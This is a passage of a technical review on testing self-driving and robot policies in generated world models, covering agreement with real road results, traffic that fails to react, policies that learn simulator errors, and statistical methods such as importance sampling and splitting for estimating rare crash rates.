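NVIDIA also replayed the driven paths through both simulators and compared the videos with real recordings. Near the recorded route, the two were about equally realistic. Further away, NuRec's Fréchet Video Distance rose sharply, while OmniDreams' stayed much steadier. This is a good reason to use a generated world for unusual manoeuvres, but the comparison covers only how the videos look. The ranking test counted only incidents close to the recorded route, so it doesn't cover the situations where OmniDreams has the clearest advantage.

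*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* compares its simulated results with road tests of real vehicles, which are a stronger reference. Xiaomi ran six versions of its driving policy in the world model and reports that their relative ranking matched the road tests. The reported correlations are −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking.

The correlations are most likely negative because one quantity is a score for which higher is better, such as the distance driven between incidents, and the other is an error rate. Good policies would then have a high value on one and a low value on the other, so a perfect match would give −1. The paper doesn't explain the minus signs or name the two quantities, but if both were error rates, a correlation of −0.88 would mean that the simulator ranked the policies almost backwards, which contradicts Xiaomi's own account.

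Six points leave a lot of uncertainty. A standard way to estimate it is to convert the correlation *r* to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), and convert back, where *n* is the number of policies. With *n* = 6, the 95% interval runs from −0.24 to −0.99 for lane changes and from −0.09 to −0.98 for late braking. The true agreement could be almost perfect or quite weak.

The six versions also come from one line of development, so if each was generally better than the last, any measure that improves over time would correlate with the road results. Xiaomi presents the two behaviours as examples and gives no correlation for collisions, which are much rarer on the road. The result is still more useful than a comparison between simulators because it connects generated driving with real driving.

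Robot researchers can directly compare a policy's success rate in a world model with its real success rate. In *Inertial Video World Models*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a robot world model that carries existing objects forward from frame to frame instead of redrawing them each time. They tested it with four versions of the robot policy RT-1, ranging from untrained or barely trained to fully trained. Each version tried to open and close a drawer 18 times in each of five world models, with at most 113 steps per attempt. After the first image, the policy received only generated frames. The table shows the average gap between these success rates and real ones from an earlier study, and how closely each model's frames matched recorded video in a separate test.

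| World model | Gap to real success rate (percentage points) | Frame fidelity (decibels, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| InertialWorld, the new model | 15.1 | 24.4 |
| WorldGym | 20.6 | 21.7 |
| Vid2World | 29.0 | 21.3 |
| RLVR-World | 31.7 | 22.0 |
| DriftWorld | 42.1 | 20.8 |

The new model had the most accurate frames and the smallest gap in success rates. Among the other models, frame accuracy poorly predicted the gap. RLVR-World had the second most accurate frames but the second largest gap.

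Inside the new model, the four policies succeeded in 14%, 56%, 58% and 69% of attempts, which ranks them correctly. The two middle figures correspond to 20 and 21 successes in 36 attempts, so their order depends on a single run. The gaps between simulated and real success rates are also uncertain, because with 18 attempts per task, even a perfect simulator could miss the true rate by about 9 points on average. The real success rates come from separate robot runs, so the study can't show whether a given failure in the model matches one on the robot.

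Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, did match individual runs. Their benchmark, WMBench, covers eight manipulation tasks and includes real runs by several versions of a robot policy, both successful and failed. A world model starts from the first image of a real run that it hasn't trained on, and the policy then acts inside the model. Ma and colleagues took 324,000 generated segments from more than 100 teams in a public competition and chained them into complete runs of 20 to 30 segments. Three people scored each run:

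| Score | Outcome compared with the real run | Quality of the video |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Same | Sound |
| 2 | Same | Distorted objects or implausible physics |
| 1 | Different | Sound |
| 0 | Different | Collapsed |

This score measures the quality of individual predictions well, but it penalizes a model equally for predicting success when the policy fails and for predicting failure when it succeeds. A model that predicted success for every real failure could score as well as one whose errors were split evenly between the two types, but only the second would get the overall success rate about right.

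Ma and colleagues then checked which automatic video measures predict the human score. Stable objects and correct perspective predicted it best, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.86, partly because the score itself rewards video quality. More surprisingly, background stability had a correlation of −0.45. A video in which nothing moves has a perfectly stable background but doesn't respond to the policy's actions. A driving model that produced such videos would be useless, and also dangerous because its frozen scenes would contain no crashes.

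The team also trained an AI judge to replace the human scorers. It gave the same score as people for 88% of more than 5,000 videos and was within one point for 99%, which Ma and colleagues call near-perfect agreement. But a score of 2 means the outcome was right and a score of 1 means it was wrong, so a one-point disagreement can be the error that matters most to a developer.

### Traffic that does not react

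The outcome of a manoeuvre often depends on other drivers. Suppose the ego vehicle moves into the next lane 8 metres ahead of a car that is travelling 3 metres per second faster. If the other driver doesn't slow down, the two cars touch after 2.7 seconds. If the driver brakes gently, at 1 metre per second squared, the gap shrinks by 3² / (2 × 1) = 4.5 metres before the speeds match, leaving 3.5 metres. The same lane change can therefore be a crash or a routine manoeuvre, depending on how the simulator models the other driver.

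Replayed traffic can't make such adjustments, and Yan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call the resulting crashes a "ghost effect" in *CausalDrive*. They point out that many world models have the same weakness because they take the future bounding boxes of all road users as inputs.

Some of these simulator errors may affect published collision rates. In another AlpaSim test, on 574 scenes, NVIDIA reports that Alpamayo 1.5 had collisions in 6.9% of runs, including rear collisions in 5.3% of runs. A rear collision can happen because the policy brakes for no reason or because the following car can't brake.

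A learned traffic model can in principle react to the ego vehicle, but may not do so reliably. In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) tested TrafficBots V1.5, a scenario model, meaning one that generates the paths of road users without camera images. In one scene, the light turns yellow. When the model controls every car, the ego vehicle drives through the junction and the car behind follows. When the researchers make the ego vehicle stop, as it did in the recording, the car behind doesn't react and hits it.

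The error probably arises because TrafficBots had learned to move all the cars together. A model that controls every car can avoid a conflict by making any of them adjust, including the ego vehicle. When a separate policy drives the ego vehicle, the model can adjust only the other cars.

Schofield and colleagues simulated 4,393 recorded scenes twice, once with the model driving every car and once with the ego vehicle replaying its recorded path. They scored realism with nine measures, including speed, distance to the nearest object and collisions. In 24.8% of scenes, the realism score fell by more than 0.05 when the ego vehicle replayed its path, and 0.05 was then the gap between TrafficBots and the best model on a public leaderboard. The cars that directly influence the ego vehicle were 68% more sensitive to the change than the cars the leaderboard normally evaluates. A model can therefore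 score well on the leaderboard and still have problems simulating the cars that matter most in a policy test.

The 24.8% figure measures losses of realism, not crashes, and comes from one traffic model. As a remedy, the researchers propose control dropout, in which some cars follow their recorded paths during training so that the model learns to drive around cars it doesn't control.

If simulated drivers always brake to make room, a policy that forces its way into small gaps will look safer than it is. Schofield and colleagues warn that models trained to control everyone may favour futures that suit all the cars, and Vista and GEM sometimes avoided a real collision by making the other vehicle change speed or direction. A simulator with this fault can also produce rear-end crashes like the one at the yellow light, which make a policy that stops look more dangerous than it is.

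In *ReactDrive*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to build other road users' reactions to the ego vehicle into the model. ReactDrive first predicts each nearby road user's position and speed from the recent video and the ego vehicle's planned path, then uses these predictions to guide the video it generates. Its average error in other road users' paths was 9.6% lower than Cosmos3's on Waymo data and 25.5% lower on nuPlan, another driving dataset. People also preferred ReactDrive's reactions in 96% of 623 comparisons with five other models.

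The path errors are good evidence of how well a simulator predicts ordinary traffic, but weak evidence of how well it predicts reactions to a new policy. A recording shows only how other drivers responded to what the ego vehicle actually did. The human ratings can cover manoeuvres the vehicle didn't make, but they measure whether a reaction looks plausible, not how often real drivers would react that way.

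ReactDrive also predicts only one reaction for each combination of past and planned path. Suppose a neighbouring driver would give way to a lane change nine times out of ten, and the tenth time would end in a crash. If the model always predicts that the driver gives way, it shows no crashes. Repeating the run changes the details of the images but not the predicted reaction.

CausalDrive receives the first image, the ego vehicle's path and a text description, but no future boxes for other road users. The prompt can make surrounding drivers yield politely or rush ahead while the ego path stays the same. This is a good way to test whether a policy depends on other drivers' courtesy, but the crash rate depends on the mix of prompts. If half the prompts describe polite drivers and nine in ten real drivers are polite, the simulated rate is too high, while a set of mostly polite prompts can make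 it too low. The prompt also sets only a general tendency and doesn't control individual drivers. Yan and colleagues claim far fewer ghost collisions than with replayed traffic, but acknowledge that eliminating them is still an open problem.

### Policies that learn the simulator's mistakes

Developers also train policies inside world models, usually with reinforcement learning. The policy tries different actions in generated scenes, and training makes the actions that earn high rewards more likely. If the model generates a success for an action that would fail in the real world, training reinforces that action.

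Suppose a robot can lift a cup with a firm grip, which works 70% of the time, or a loose grip, which works 20% of the time. The world model simulates the firm grip correctly but shows the loose one succeeding 75% of the time. A policy that starts with the firm grip can raise its simulated success rate from 70% to 75% by switching to the loose one, but its real success rate then falls to 20%.

Simulator errors do more harm when a policy is trained in the simulator than when a finished policy is tested there. A finished policy meets the errors only where its normal behaviour leads to them, whereas a policy in training tries many actions and settles on whatever earns the most reward, even if that reward comes from an error. A recall figure measured before training may therefore no longer apply afterwards. Learning to exploit errors may also partly explain why the Pong players that Lu and colleagues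 trained inside frozen world models did so badly in the real game.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, reduce the reward when the generated video seems unreliable. They first have the world model generate videos for actions whose real outcomes they have recorded, both successes and failures. They compare each generated video with the recording on image features, depth, motion and picture quality, and combine the results into a hallucination score between 0 and 1. A separate network then learns to predict this score from eight generated frames, the actions, the current image and the first image of the run. During training, the policy receives the reward

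R̂ = (1 − α·H)·R,

where *R* is here the original reward, not recall, *H* is the predicted hallucination score and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. If *H* is 0.8, the policy loses 24% of its reward with *α* = 0.3 and 80% with *α* = 1.

One team trained a robot policy in a world model of the LIBERO simulator and then measured its success in LIBERO itself, so the final test did not depend on the world model's errors.

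| Training | Average success on three LIBERO suites | Success on a real G1 humanoid robot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy before reinforcement learning | 48.7% | 27 of 40 |
| WoVR, without a hallucination penalty | 60.9% | 29 of 40 |
| HaWMPO | 63.7% | 32 of 40 |

Training inside the world model produced most of the improvement, so these errors did not prevent the policy from learning useful behaviour. The evidence that the hallucination penalty helps is weaker. HaWMPO beat WoVR by 2.8 points on LIBERO overall, but WoVR did better on one of the three suites. Chen and colleagues chose *α* separately for each suite, which favours their method. They also report 66.2% for one suite in the experiment on *α* but 61.6% for the same suite in the main comparison, a difference larger than the overall lead. On the real robot, five more successes in 40 attempts than the original policy could easily be due to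 chance.

The comparison with WoVR also leaves out part of that method. The original updates the world model as the policy changes, which addresses the fall in recall during training. Chen and colleagues trained each world model once and kept it fixed so that all methods had the same conditions.

The reward formula also corrects false successes but not false failures. If the model shows a bad grip succeeding and the score is high, the policy receives less reward. If the model shows a good grip failing, the reward is already zero and the penalty doesn't change it, so the policy still learns to avoid an action that would have worked.

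For driving, *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* reports similar training, with penalties for collisions, leaving the road and coming too close to other vehicles. Over 1,000 test scenes, the trained policy had 4 collisions (0.4%), while the strongest comparison policy had 12 (1.2%). The test scenes were new, but Xiaomi generated them with its world model, so anything the policy had learned about the model's mistakes could have improved its score.

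One of Xiaomi's examples shows how this might happen. A stopped vehicle blocks the lane. The comparison policy waits behind it, and a following vehicle hits the policy's car. The trained policy drives round the stopped vehicle through a gap in the left lane. Xiaomi presents this as better driving, and it may be. But most real drivers would stop behind a waiting car, and the simulator takes the positions of other road users as an input, so the following vehicle may have been unable to brake. If so, training taught the policy that waiting is dangerous, much as the car behind at the yellow light would teach a policy not to stop.

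## How can the rate of very rare crashes be estimated from generated scenarios?

A developer who knows a simulator's recall and false collision rate still has to see enough crashes to estimate how often they happen. US drivers have about two reported crashes per million miles, and a good driving policy should have fewer, so almost all its simulated runs end safely. Several statistical methods can estimate rates this small from a manageable number of runs. To convert the result into a real-world crash rate, the developer also has to know how likely the generated scenarios are in real traffic.

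### What a test without crashes can show

Suppose that a policy completes *N* independent runs without a crash. If its true crash rate is *p* per run, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^N. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/N,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 runs without a crash, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000.

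Kalra and Paddock (2016) estimated in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. The fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the report, gives the report's figures for human drivers, and the last column of the table applies the rule of three to them.

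| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without the event needed to show a rate no higher than this |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

These distances are minimums, since they assume that nothing goes wrong. To estimate a death rate to within about 10%, a fleet would need to record about 100 deaths, which would take 9 billion miles at the human rate.

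Fleets have grown since 2016, but the problem remains for the rarest events. Even if nobody had died in the 127 million driverless miles that Waymo reported, the death rate could still be more than twice the human rate. Miles driven are also direct evidence only about the software that drove them. If a new version of Baidu's software had no crashes in its 700,000 kilometres (435,000 miles) of supervised driving, its crash rate could still be 6.9 per million miles, over three times the US human rate for reported crashes.

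### Making crashes common and correcting the count

In plain simulation, a tester draws scenarios as often as they occur in traffic and counts the crashes. This avoids the danger of road testing but needs just as many runs. With N runs and a crash probability of p per run, the standard error of the estimated crash rate is about 1/√(Np) of the rate itself. If a policy crashes in one run in a million, the tester needs 100 million runs, with about 100 crashes, to reduce the standard error to 10% of the rate. At the speed of the Wisconsin researchers' neutral world model, 100 million runs of 20 seconds each would take about 360 years on one machine.

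Importance sampling avoids this by running dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and weighting the results to correct for it. Let *P(x)* be the probability of scenario *x* in real traffic and *q(x)* its probability in the test. *I(x)* is 1 if the policy crashes and 0 if it does not. The crash rate is then

p = Σ P(x)·I(x) = Σ q(x)·[P(x)/q(x)]·I(x).

The second sum is an average over scenarios drawn from *q*, with each crash weighted by *W(x) = P(x)/q(x)*. To estimate it, the tester runs *N* scenarios from *q*, adds up the weights of the crashes and divides by *N*. The estimate is correct on average for any *q* that can produce every scenario in which the policy would crash.

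In the ideal case, crashes occur in 10% of the test runs and all have the same weight. For a true rate of one in a million, that weight is 10⁻⁶ / 0.1 = 10⁻⁵. The variance of a single run's result is

0.1 × (10⁻⁵)² − (10⁻⁶)² = 9 × 10⁻¹²,

so the standard error after *N* runs is 3 × 10⁻⁶ / √N. It falls to a tenth of the true rate when *N* is 900. About 90 weighted crashes then give the same precision as 100 million ordinary runs.

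### When the weights are uneven

Real tests fall short of this because some crashes have much larger weights than others. If crashes occur in a share *s* of the runs, and *v* is the variance of their weights divided by the square of the average weight, a 10% standard error takes

N = 100 × [(1 + v)/s − 1] runs.

Suppose that crashes again occur in 10% of runs, but one crash in 100 has 100 times the weight of the others. Then *v* is 24.5, and the tester needs about 25,400 runs instead of 900. The heavy crashes contribute half of the true rate but appear in only one run in 1,000, so a test of 900 runs has a 41% chance of containing none of them. In that case, the estimate is about half the true rate, but the calculated standard error is still only 10% because all the observed weights are equal.

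A tester who can put an upper limit on the weights can get a stricter guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that an average of bounded values is far from the true value. Under this inequality, estimating the crash rate to within 10% with 95% confidence takes 18,400 runs in the ideal case and 47 million in the uneven one. The latter is nearly half as many as plain simulation needs. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an importance-sampling estimator with guarantees of this type for a fixed number of runs.

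Uneven weights arise easily because a scenario consists of many small decisions by other drivers. At the University of Michigan, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, multiply the weights of the individual steps:

W = Π P(u_k | s_k) / q(u_k | s_k),

where *u_k* is what the surrounding vehicles do at step *k* and *s_k* is the traffic situation at that moment. Suppose that a driver would cut in dangerously with a probability of 1 in 10,000 at each step, and the test raises this to 1 in 10. A cut-in at the first step has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001. Each step at which the driver could have cut in but did not multiplies the weight by 0.9999 / 0.9 = 1.11. After 20 such steps, the same cut-in has 8 times the weight, although the two crashes may look identical.

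Liu and colleagues limit this by making only one vehicle more aggressive at each step. To choose it, their program multiplies the probability of each manoeuvre a vehicle could make by the estimated chance that it leads to a crash, adds up the results for each vehicle, and picks the vehicle with the highest total. All the other vehicles drive naturally, so their probabilities cancel out of the weight. The program estimates the chance of a crash using a model of a human driver in place of the policy under test. If the policy fails in situations that a human would handle easily, nothing in the program makes those situations more frequent, and the few that occur will have large weights.

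### Training traffic to find the dangerous moments

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, used a neural network to decide when a surrounding vehicle should do something dangerous. Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this because crashes are so rare that nearly all the training data is uninformative. Their dense version deletes every time step at which no crash is possible within a short time and joins the rest together. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while the same network trained on all the data made no progress.

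Causing crashes is not enough for estimating a rate, because the weights must also stay even. Feng and colleagues therefore derived the reward from the variance. They collect training runs with one fixed way of driving, *b*, and use them to improve another, *π*. A run without a crash earns nothing, and a crash earns

r = −W_π · W_b.

Averaged over the runs drawn from *b*, this equals

−Σ q_b · (P/q_π) · (P/q_b) · I = −Σ (P²/q_π) · I.

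The sum on the right is the only part of the estimate's variance that depends on *π*, so the network's reward is highest when the variance is lowest. Keeping *b* fixed was essential, because when the network learned from its own runs, it caused more and more crashes but the test built from it underestimated the crash rate.

In the main experiment, a car drove 400 metres on a simulated two-lane motorway. To narrow the interval to 30% on either side of the estimate, plain simulation needed 190 million tests and the trained traffic needed 91,000 on average, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. This comparison excludes the work of training the traffic. The same traffic gave a speed-up of about 1,000 times for a second driving model, without further training.

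The experiment also shows how much uneven weights can increase the number of tests needed. The trained traffic raised the share of tests that ended in a crash by a factor of about 20,000, from 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.21 × 10⁻³. With equal weights, about 9,400 tests would therefore have been enough, but the experiment took ten times as many.

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they match plain simulation in the same traffic model. Their method produces these estimates faster than plain simulation, but it can't correct them if the simulated drivers behave unrealistically.

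### Splitting a crash into smaller steps

Physicists devised splitting around 1950 to calculate how many particles get through thick shielding. It reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. For driving, the steps could be shrinking values of the time left before a collision:

1. The tester runs many ordinary scenarios and saves the state of each one that reaches the first danger level.
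2. The tester restarts the simulation many times from the saved states, with new random numbers, and saves the runs that reach the second level.
3. This continues until some runs end in a crash.

The estimated crash rate is the product of the shares of runs that pass each level. With six levels and a tenth of the runs passing each, the rate is one in a million. In an idealised version, where all the states saved at a level are equally dangerous, the estimate's relative variance is the sum of (1 − p_i)/(N·p_i) over the levels, where p_i is the share of runs that pass level i and N is the number of runs per level. With p_i at 0.1, a 10% standard error takes 5,400 runs per level, or 32,400 in all. That is many more than the 900 that ideal importance sampling needs, but splitting doesn't need a formula for the probability of a scenario, only a simulator that draws scenarios at the right frequency.

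This makes splitting attractive for video world models, which generate futures without outputting their probabilities. A tester would save the recent frames, the car's calculated position and the policy's internal memory, then start several runs from that point, each with different random noise. Splitting only works if these runs can differ from one another, and they rarely would in ReactDrive, which predicts a single reaction for each planned path. A saved state can also contain a visual error, such as a missing cyclist, which every run started from it would inherit.

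Splitting also works poorly for sudden events. When a child runs out from behind a van, a harmless situation can become an unavoidable crash in a fraction of a second. If only one run in 100,000 passes a level, then by the variance formula, splitting needs nearly as many runs as plain simulation of an event that rare.

### Searching for the likeliest crash

Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first applied to an aircraft collision-avoidance system, trains a program to attack the policy. At each step, the program chooses a disturbance, such as noise in the car's measurements or a swerve by another driver. Its reward is

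Σ log P(disturbance at each step) − penalty if there is no crash,

where the penalty is often larger the further the run was from a crash. A very unlikely disturbance costs a lot of reward, so the program looks for the most probable sequence that makes the policy fail.

A search for the most likely crash finds one crash and its probability, not the total probability of all crashes. Suppose the most likely crash has a probability of 1 in 10 million, and 50 other crashes each have a probability of 1 in 20 million. The total is 2.6 in a million, 26 times the probability of the crash the search found.

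Other researchers train a diffusion model to generate varied sequences of disturbances that cause a crash, ideally in proportion to how often they would really occur. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that both this method and adaptive stress testing found failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where plain simulation found none. Earlier demonstrations had used simple academic driving programs. The paper also analyzes the failures for common patterns in the sensor noise, which helps engineers reproduce a fault in other scenes.

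A model that generates failures can easily miss some kinds of failure. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes a model trained on collisions at a junction where another vehicle could come from any of four directions. Collisions with vehicles from the north were much more common and soon dominated the training data, so the model overlooked the other directions. The researchers ended up training a separate model for each scenario.

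*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared generated failures with those from plain simulation and reported a coverage score of 0.80 out of 1. The missing failures were very rare ones with unusual sideways movement, caused by abnormal steering after the collision, so they probably matter little here. Someone testing a real policy has no complete set of failures from plain simulation to compare with, and can't tell whether the missing ones matter.

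### Why a found crash is not a rate

Much of the recent research on generated traffic aims to produce crashes rather than estimate how often they occur. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviews 91 studies, most of which used generative models to create, alter or interpret test scenarios.

STRIVE, a method from 2022, starts with a traffic model trained on recorded driving. It adjusts the model's inputs until another vehicle collides with the car under test, while keeping the paths as plausible as possible according to the same model. It then discards scenes in which the car had no safe path. STRIVE searches for crashes one at a time and doesn't add up their probabilities.

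Nexus is a diffusion model that generates the paths of all the vehicles in a scene. A developer can give any vehicle a goal, and can cause a collision by choosing a place the ego vehicle is about to reach. To generate new scenes in bulk, the developers of Nexus mix free traffic, traffic with goals and attacks on the ego vehicle in the ratio 4:4:2. They chose the 20% share of attacks, so the crash rate in the resulting data does not reflect the rate on the road.

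Scenario models running without attacks don't give a usable crash rate either. In *AutoWorld*, Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart (2026) ran seven models on nuPlan scenes. On their collision measure, where lower is better, Nexus scored 27.2 and the others ranged from 8.1 to 36.9. All seven simulate the same kind of recorded driving, so this more than fourfold difference must come mostly from the models, not the traffic.

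In *Gen-NCAP*, Li, Wang and colleagues also generate camera images, starting with a text prompt such as one for a white car crossing ahead. One model generates a 3D car, another plans its path, and their program inserts it into a 3D reconstruction of a recorded street. A video model then repairs visual faults in the images. The benchmark has 300 scenarios of eight types, based on European crash-avoidance tests. Four driving policies crashed in 85% to 88% of the scenarios.

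Nobody would conclude that these policies crash on 85% of real drives. To get a rate per mile, a tester has to know how often a car meets each type of scenario:

crashes per mile = Σ λ_k · c_k,

where *λ_k* is the number of times per mile that scenario type *k* occurs and *c_k* is the share of those occasions on which the policy crashes. Gen-NCAP measures something like *c_k* but not *λ_k*. If a car meets a scenario once in 10 million miles and crashes 85% of the time, the scenario adds 0.085 crashes per million miles. If the car meets it once in 10,000 miles, it adds 85. The same gap affects hazards that an engineer types into a prompt.

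Which of two policies is safer can depend on how often each type of scenario occurs on real roads. In one type of Gen-NCAP scenario, the policy DiffusionDrive crashed in 80% of runs and VAD in 94%. In another, DiffusionDrive crashed in every run and VAD in 89%. Their overall crash rates are almost identical, at 85.0% and 85.3%, but the policy that does better in the more common scenario would be safer.

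Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Michigan tested the basic driving skills of the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. It failed 8 of 14 skills and hit the pedestrian in 79% of cases where someone crossed away from a crosswalk. The team chose these cases to cover a range of difficulty, with more of the harder ones, so the 79% figure shows a serious weakness but not how often the software would hit a pedestrian in real traffic.

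### Crash types that a model cannot generate

Importance sampling and splitting both assume that the scenario model's probabilities are correct. Suppose a policy's true crash rate is one in a million runs, and half of its crashes involve vans that cross its path while the other half involve cars that drift out of the oncoming lane. If the scenario model never lets a car drift out of its lane but is otherwise accurate, plain simulation will, on average, estimate a crash rate of one in two million.

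| Runs | Estimated crashes per million runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 10 billion | 0.5 | 0.007 |
| 1 trillion | 0.5 | 0.0007 |

More runs reduce the random error in the estimate but not the error that comes from the model. Importance sampling reaches the same estimate with fewer runs. A tester can force a car into the oncoming lane, but the model gives that scenario probability *P(x)* = 0, so the crash gets a weight of zero. Splitting misses these crashes too, because no run reaches the first danger level through a car entering the oncoming lane. More generally, if crashes of type *k* have true probability *p_k* and the model gives them probability *b_k·p_k*, the estimate approaches Σ *b_k·p_k*. Here *b* is 0 for oncoming-lane crashes and 1 for the other type.

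Developers can create such gaps unintentionally. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) compares its method with a traffic predictor that keeps only the six most likely behaviours it has learned. This is sensible for predicting ordinary traffic but removes many rare and dangerous behaviours.

A tester can find some of the gaps by checking whether the model can generate real crashes that it has not trained on. If it can reproduce all of 300 crashes chosen at random, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on the share of crashes that it cannot reproduce. This does not show whether the model gives crashes the right probability, which is harder to establish.

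### Calibrating rare behaviour

Researchers usually fit traffic models to recorded driving, which contains very few extreme manoeuvres. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to predict a vehicle's average acceleration over the next 0.2 seconds and its standard deviation. The paper then measures how many standard deviations the real acceleration is from the prediction.

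Many traffic models assume that these departures follow a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution, in which a departure of more than five standard deviations happens about once in 1.7 million actions. Chen and colleagues found that such departures were on average about 71,000 times as common in recorded driving. They propose a distribution with a much heavier tail:

P(departure larger than σ) = (1 + σ/a)^(1/k), with a > 0 and k < 0.

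With typical values from their data (*a* = 5 and *k* = −0.21), the probability of a departure of more than five standard deviations is 3.7%, and of more than ten is 0.5%.

If the Gaussian has a standard deviation of one, as the paper describes it, the factor of 71,000 means that about 4% of real actions lie more than five standard deviations from the mean. No distribution can have more than 4% of its values more than five of its own standard deviations from its mean, so the network's standard deviations are almost certainly too small. A Gaussian with a wider spread would close part of the gap, but its tail would still be too thin.

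Chen and colleagues then simulated traffic with both distributions. With the Gaussian, human-driven cars had no crashes in 35.3 million miles. By the rule of three, their crash rate was below 0.085 per million miles, less than a twentieth of the real rate of about 2. With the heavier tail, the rate was 3.1 per million miles, which does not differ significantly from the real one. This is encouraging because the heavy-tailed model used no crash data. But the reported test statistic implies that the estimate rests on only about four crashes, so the model's true rate could be anywhere from 0.8 to 7.9 per million miles.

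The Michigan team instead calibrates its traffic model to crash records. At each step, a simulated driver may, with a small probability, fail to notice one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The program runs the simulation, compares the number of crashes of each type with the records, and scales each kind of error up or down by at most a factor of two. It repeats this until the two distributions are close. The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records.

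Much of this agreement comes from the fitting, so it doesn't show that the model would predict another city's crash rate. The model's drivers make errors by failing to notice someone. The model has no obvious equivalent of a driver who notices the hazard but loses control of the car, although Liu and colleagues cite research that attributes about 11% of crashes to errors in performing a manoeuvre. The fitting could compensate for these missing crashes by adding more of another kind. The total would then be right for human drivers but possibly wrong for a policy that handles the two kinds differently.

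Police records also leave out many minor crashes. RAND estimates that the United States has 382 crashes per 100 million miles when unreported ones are included, twice the reported rate. If a simulator counts every contact, comparing the policy's crash rate with the reported human rate makes the policy look worse than it is.

Using this traffic model and importance sampling, Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware.Universe crashes about 3 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The test revealed a fault at roundabouts, which the software's developers then fixed. An earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), ran about 3,500 test drives in 936 hours on cloud computers. Autoware.Universe is a weak test of the statistical method because it crashes about once every 330 miles, so plain simulation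 of 33,000 miles would already show about 100 crashes. The method would matter far more for a policy as safe as a human driver.

*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) argues that existing crash generators distort how people behave, how vehicles move and how often each type of crash occurs. Its method, CrashSim, looks up real crashes that happened in similar settings and uses them to guide the simulated drivers.

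### When a world model supplies the images

These calibrated models generate paths, not video. A tester could sample traffic from one of them with known probabilities, then use a world model to generate what the car's cameras would record. Any real crashes that the world model fails to show would lower the estimate further.

Invented crashes can distort the estimate more, because importance sampling gives ordinary runs a large weight. In the ideal test of 900 runs, about 810 end safely. These represent nearly all normal driving, so their average weight is about 1.1, compared with 0.00001 for a crash. If the world model turns one of these safe runs into a crash, the estimate rises by 1.1/900, or about 1,200 times the true crash rate. With a false collision rate of only 0.05%, about one test in three would include at least one such crash. But the test produces only about 90 crash videos, so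 people can review them all, starting with those that have the largest weights.

A tester could also apply importance sampling to the world model's random noise, which has a known probability. StressDream already steers this noise towards collisions, but to find them rather than to estimate their rate. A video needs so many noise values that small changes to them add up. If the steering shifts 100,000 values by 0.01 standard deviations each, in ways that have no effect on the crash, the importance weights vary so much that the tester needs about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as many runs as without those shifts.

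Even a precise estimate from generated scenarios would only give the crash rate under the probabilities the world model assigns, and DriveOddsBench can't check those probabilities for an event that happens once in a million.

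## Do 3D geometry, occupancy grids and physics engines prevent these errors?

Adding 3D structure prevents only some of these errors. A purely generated world has no record of where its objects are, so cars can vanish, merge or pass through one another. Developers can keep such a record outside the video model and make the model draw the scene to match it. The table lists four ways to do this, starting with the one that relies most on the video model.

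| Design | What sets positions and shapes | What moves things | What the video model adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map and boxes | A lane map and a box for each road user | Separate traffic and vehicle programs | All appearance, and anything without a box |
| Occupancy grid | A predicted 3D grid of filled cells | The network that predicts the grid | All appearance |
| Repaired reconstruction | A 3D copy of a recorded street | Recorded or simulated paths | Corrections to damaged views |
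| Physics engine | 3D models of the objects | Calculated forces and contacts | Realistic appearance, or nothing |

### Drawing over a map of lanes and boxes

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* describes a world model that supplies only the camera images for AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source driving simulator. AlpaSim consists of separate programs that exchange messages. One cycle works like this:

1. The driving policy receives the latest frames and returns a planned path.
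2. One program calculates how the car would move along that path, and another supplies the paths of the other road users.
3. The renderer draws lane lines, crossings, signs and a shaded box for each road user as a plain coloured picture, seen from each camera's future position.
4. OmniDreams turns these pictures into realistic frames, guided by its own recent frames and a text description of the weather and light.
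5. The frames go back to the policy.

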